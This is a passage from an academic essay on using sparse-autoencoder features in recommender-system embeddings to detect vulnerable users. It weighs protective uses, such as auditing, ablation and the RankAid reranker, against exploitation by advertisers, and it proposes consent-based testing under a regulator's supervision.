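Naming features is useful because an auditor can then list them, check which items they promote and ask the platform to remove them. A researcher with labels can also fit a probe to a dense embedding and remove the direction it finds. Kozaczuk and colleagues therefore overstate the contrast when they argue that one can detect, exclude or ablate named sensitive features but that a dense embedding does not allow this. An SAE's advantage over a probe is that it can suggest what to look for when there are no labels.

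Removing a feature may also leave some of the information behind, because other features can contain it, especially after feature splitting, and a retrained model may learn it again. Correcting the recommendations directly has limits too. Strümke and colleagues note that standard fairness methods can even out small differences between groups, but would not work well if most of the vulnerable people were also the people a system targets.

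A platform could instead keep the information and use it to protect people. *First, do no harm* (Díaz-Álvarez, Lara-Cabrera et al., 2026) proposes RankAid, which reorders a recommender's list according to how vulnerable the user currently is. It lowers items that could be dangerous for someone with suicidal thoughts and raises items with therapeutic value. The researchers tested it on MovieLens, using language models to rate the films for risk and benefit. MovieLens contains no information about users' mental health, so the test cannot show whether the method would help anyone at risk. A real system would also need a reliable estimate of vulnerability, which nobody has yet found inside a recommender.

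The same estimate would be valuable to someone who wanted to exploit it. Kozaczuk and colleagues acknowledge that searchable embeddings make it easier to infer sensitive traits such as recent life events. Their method names each feature from the histories of ten people who activate it and ten who don't, so a dictionary of 512 features requires at most 10,240 histories. Anyone with those histories and the embeddings of 100 million people could search all 100 million in plain language.

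Errors matter much less to an advertiser than to someone trying to help. In the base-rate example, a casino would have to show 20 adverts to reach each person with a gambling problem if it advertised to everyone, but only about 3.4 if it advertised only to flagged users. The 950 false positives would mean 950 wasted adverts for the casino, whereas a platform that restricted flagged accounts would wrongly restrict 950 people. A detector can therefore be accurate enough to exploit vulnerable users well before it is accurate enough to justify strong protective measures.

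Vulnerable users can be exploited without named features, though. An advertiser with a list of known problem gamblers can already look for users with similar embeddings, a common technique called lookalike modelling. A recommender trained on engagement can also learn to exploit a pattern that nobody has named. Named features would be most useful to someone who has the embeddings but no list of known vulnerable users.

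Both uses have precedents at Facebook. Strümke and colleagues report that by 2023 the company had offered suicide prevention tools for more than ten years. They also cite the leaked document about insecure teenagers, which described how Facebook could target "moments when young people need a confidence boost". They argue that models that detect vulnerability by accident or in secret are riskier than models built openly to detect it, and that banning the research could prevent useful interventions. But they consider labelled datasets of vulnerable people too dangerous to create, and the gambling test would need such a dataset.

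That is a strong objection, but the size of the risk depends on who holds the data. An operator could survey its own customers with their consent, run the test under a regulator's supervision, and then delete the survey answers and the hidden states linked to them. It could publish whether the recommender responds to problem gambling without publishing the feature's direction or the names of the customers who activate it. Outside researchers could not then repeat the analysis, so the regulator would have to check it instead.
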